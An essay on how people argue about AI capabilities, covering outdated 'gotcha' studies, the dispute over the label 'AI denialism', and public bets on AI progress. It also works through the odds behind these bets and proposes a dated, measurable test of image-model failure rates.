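In April 2026, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reported that "LLMs are unreliable at character counting". Its tests covered models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, all released in 2024, and they scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same number, usually one. Two of the models it examined in detail had only about three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is very small by current standards.

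These models suited the paper's purpose, which was to investigate how the mistakes arise inside a model. That requires access to the model's internals, and small models take less compute to study. But anyone who quotes the paper's conclusion as a finding about AI in 2026 is relying on models at least a year and a half old. In 19 months, METR's time horizons would grow about 6.6-fold if they doubled every seven months, and 27-fold if they doubled every four. Spelling may not improve at the same pace, and models still receive text as tokens, so the weakness may well persist. Repeating the test on a current model would show whether it does.

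Marcus handled the problem better in 2026. When he reprinted a list of weaknesses from the summer of 2025, including counting letters and following the rules of chess, he told readers when he had written it. But parts of the list are now out of date. Marcus had written that he saw no evidence that language models could outcompete human scientists and technologists at anything except menial work, such as autocomplete for coding. That is no longer a reasonable description of mathematics after the proofs of 2026.

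### The motive

In March 2026 the journalist Jesse Singal wrote an article about what he considers "artificial intelligence denialism on the left". He then said in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article* that the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, let moral outrage distort their judgement of how useful AI is. Bender had suggested that a writer who wanted to start learning why Rome fell should ask a librarian instead of an AI system. Singal called this silly, but apologised for making the same mistake by describing librarians' work too dismissively.

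Even if he is right about Bender's outrage, he could be wrong about how AI systems compare with librarians. Someone could test this by putting the same questions to both and asking historians to grade the answers without knowing who wrote them.

Bender (2026) had already objected to the label in January, in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, saying that it portrays critics as frightened, ill-informed or engaged in wishful thinking, and so lets people dismiss them without answering them. Her complaint is fair, though she calls the other side "tech bros" and "AI boosters". She also rejects a request by Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that critics help set AI the hardest possible tests, because she doesn't think it is her job to test companies' products. Much of her opposition concerns labour, data and the power of technology companies, so higher test scores wouldn't refute it, but it also gives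 little reason to expect AI to score badly.

The word "denialism" hides this difference. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, applies it to articles that portray chatbots as unable to do basic tasks, a claim anyone can check. The writer Freddie deBoer asked Singal whether it was denialism to point out that models hallucinate, or that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, keeps making short-term predictions that don't come true. These claims also need to be checked separately. Taylor checked Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and marked it false as of September 2025.

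Marcus similarly accuses people who predicted that AGI was imminent of giving AI companies "essentially free publicity" and helping to make them rich. He allows that their intentions were mostly good, so he is objecting to the effects of their predictions, which could be as bad as he says even if AGI is near.

Motives do matter when people have to take someone's word for something. If a company would announce a breakthrough 90% of the time when it had one and 60% of the time when it didn't, its announcement should multiply the odds of a breakthrough by only 1.5. If an independent tester would confirm a real breakthrough 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, the tester's confirmation should multiply the odds by nine. The company's motives hardly matter when it offers a proof that anyone can check by computer.

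### Why gotchas spread

People may keep arguing this way for several reasons. They share the most ridiculous answers out of the thousands that AI gives. A paper's title is easier to quote than a sentence containing "may". Someone who says AI is useless is also easier to answer than someone who expects capable AI and slow economic change.

Studies of political argument support some of this. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden analysed about 2.7 million posts by American news organisations and members of Congress in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021). Each additional word about the opposing political side was associated with about 67% higher odds of the post being shared. More in Common's survey *The Perception Gap* (2019) found that Democrats and Republicans each thought almost twice as many of their opponents held extreme views as actually did. Neither study was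 about AI, and the first can't show that the words caused the sharing. The idea that qualifications disappear because they make a claim less shareable is still conjecture.

For AI itself, the evidence is anecdotal. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes a post with over 70,000 likes that dismissed AI because it "autocompletes sentences", a popular version of Bender's more developed view. The likes show that the post reached many people, but not why it spread. The technologist Anil Dash, quoted by Willison (2025), agrees with almost every common criticism of AI. But he thinks critics have been competing to make the most scathing version of these criticisms, and that this has done nothing to slow adoption.

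### Three public bets

People can replace a gotcha with a claim that has a date, a measure and a probability, as Cotra did with her ten forecasts for 2026. Exact wording helps even the person who wrote the forecast. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thought AI had clearly overtaken her forecast about mathematics journals until she graded it. A bet adds a penalty for being wrong and usually an agreed judge.

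| Bet | The AI optimist wins if | Stakes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett against Bryan Caplan, January 2023 | By 30 January 2029, an AI gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six latest midterm exams | $500 each | GPT-4 soon got As on two exams, but Caplan didn't concede |
| Scott Alexander against a commenter called Vitor, June 2022 | By June 2025, an image model gets at least three of five prompts exactly right, with ten images per prompt | $100 each | Alexander won |
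| Miles Brundage against Gary Marcus, December 2024 | By the end of 2027, AI can do at least eight of ten tasks | $20,000 from Brundage or $2,000 from Marcus, to charity | Open |

Caplan, an economist, made his bet after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics exam. In *AI Bet!*, he reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that he had expected an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had a 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As out of six would be 7 in 64, or 11%. After seeing GPT-4's result, he put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%.

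He then set GPT-4 a newer exam, partly in case it had seen the first one in training. It got another A, as Caplan (2023) reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Caplan concluded that base rates had failed him, but his main mistake was to apply one to the wrong question, since a technology can fall far short of its promises and still pass an economics exam.

Alexander bet that image models would learn to combine objects correctly, for example by putting lipstick on a fox in an astronaut's arms rather than on the astronaut. He claimed to have won in September 2022, but professional data labellers judged the images correct for only one of the five prompts. In January 2024 they accepted two. By June 2025 ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first try, and the agreed judge ruled in Alexander's favour, as he reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

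Scott Alexander won his bet on compositionality in image models, but it took three years, and he had originally expected such problems to disappear within "a few months". Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) were also too early, giving a 90% chance of a win in 2023 that didn't happen.

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list tasks that range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. Three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so AI can't complete eight tasks without doing at least one of these. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four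 of the tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor marks this as correct.

### What a lost bet proves

If someone risks *a* dollars to win *b*, the bet pays on average when their chance of winning is above

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000 if AI does eight of the tasks, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 91% confident that it will. Marcus can expect to profit if he thinks the chance is any lower. They therefore warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. If Brundage wins, that won't show that Marcus was sure AI would fail.

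Some people make bets they expect to lose. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) describe a bet in which Remmelt risked $5,000 to win $25,000 if AI companies' revenues collapsed by the end of 2026. He gave himself about a one-in-four chance, so he expected to lose three times out of four but gain $2,500 on average. His opponent put the chance of a crash at 4%. No crash was 75% likely on Remmelt's view and 96% likely on his opponent's, so that outcome would favour the opponent's view by only 1.3 to 1.

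Proponents may take long odds too. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three of them, including the philosopher William MacAskill, stake $60,000 against $240,000 that American real GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The bet is worth taking if they put the chance above 20%, so losing it wouldn't show that they had thought explosive growth likely.

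A bet's conditions can also decide it for reasons that have little to do with the main dispute. DeBoer has a bet running until February 2029 that he wins only if all of his economic conditions hold. Kling points out in *AI and the Economy* that DeBoer could lose because a small occupation shrinks by half. Ten independent conditions with a 95% chance each would all hold only about 60% of the time. In another bet, two forecasters wagered that AI would take longer to reach certain milestones. One of them says in a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that his timelines were too long, but also that he chose the milestones carelessly and hadn't noticed that existing trends would reach them.

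The winner can claim too much as well. Alexander wrote that he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", the ability to build a picture correctly from its described parts. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but replied that five prompts can't establish mastery, especially when they had been public for three years and could have entered the training data. Alexander also included a harder prompt that ChatGPT 4o got wrong. His win is good evidence that those five pictures didn't require an entirely new kind of AI, but weaker evidence that AI can correctly draw whatever someone describes.

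### Turning a gotcha into a question

Marcus backed up his reply with a gotcha of his own. He asked ChatGPT 4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such failures in under an hour. He predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but didn't give a probability or say how to measure this.

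The claim that failures are "easy to find" can be expressed as a failure rate. If a critic tries one prompt a minute and finds six failures in an hour, the rate is 10%. Both sides could then agree in advance to test whether, on 31 December 2027, the best publicly available image model fails at least 20 of 200 new prompts.

The critic would write the prompts before seeing any results, with at most five characters or objects in each and no more than one unusual feature apiece. A prompt would count only if four out of five ordinary adults could sketch it correctly, with stick figures allowed. A prediction-market question, *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, uses a similar human standard for reasoning puzzles, but it is about whether any such task exists, so a single puzzle that AI can't solve could decide it. One odd example is much less likely to settle a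 question about a failure rate.

Only the model's first picture for each prompt should count. Alexander's bet allowed ten, so a model that draws a scene correctly a quarter of the time would have had a 94% chance of passing that prompt. Three judges who don't know about the bet would then compare each picture with its description, and a picture would fail only if two of them found the same error. With 200 prompts, a model with a true failure rate of 5% would reach 20 failures in fewer than one test in 100, and a model with a rate of 20% would almost always reach that number. If the true rate is close to 10%, the model could fall on either side of it.

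The two sides also need to agree on what they are testing. Alexander expects future systems to draw a picture in stages and check it against the prompt, but Marcus might attribute such a system's success to tools outside the language model. They could use the product as sold for the main test and run a separate test of the model without extra tools. Only the second test would bear on Marcus's claim that the failures come from limits inherent in language models.

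Finally, each side would state the probability of at least 20 failures. Suppose Marcus said 85% and Alexander 30%. At least 20 failures would then favour Marcus by 85 to 30, or about 2.8 to 1, and fewer than 20 would favour Alexander by 70 to 15, or about 4.7 to 1. If both said 60%, they would learn that they agree on this question, even if they disagree about what the pictures mean.
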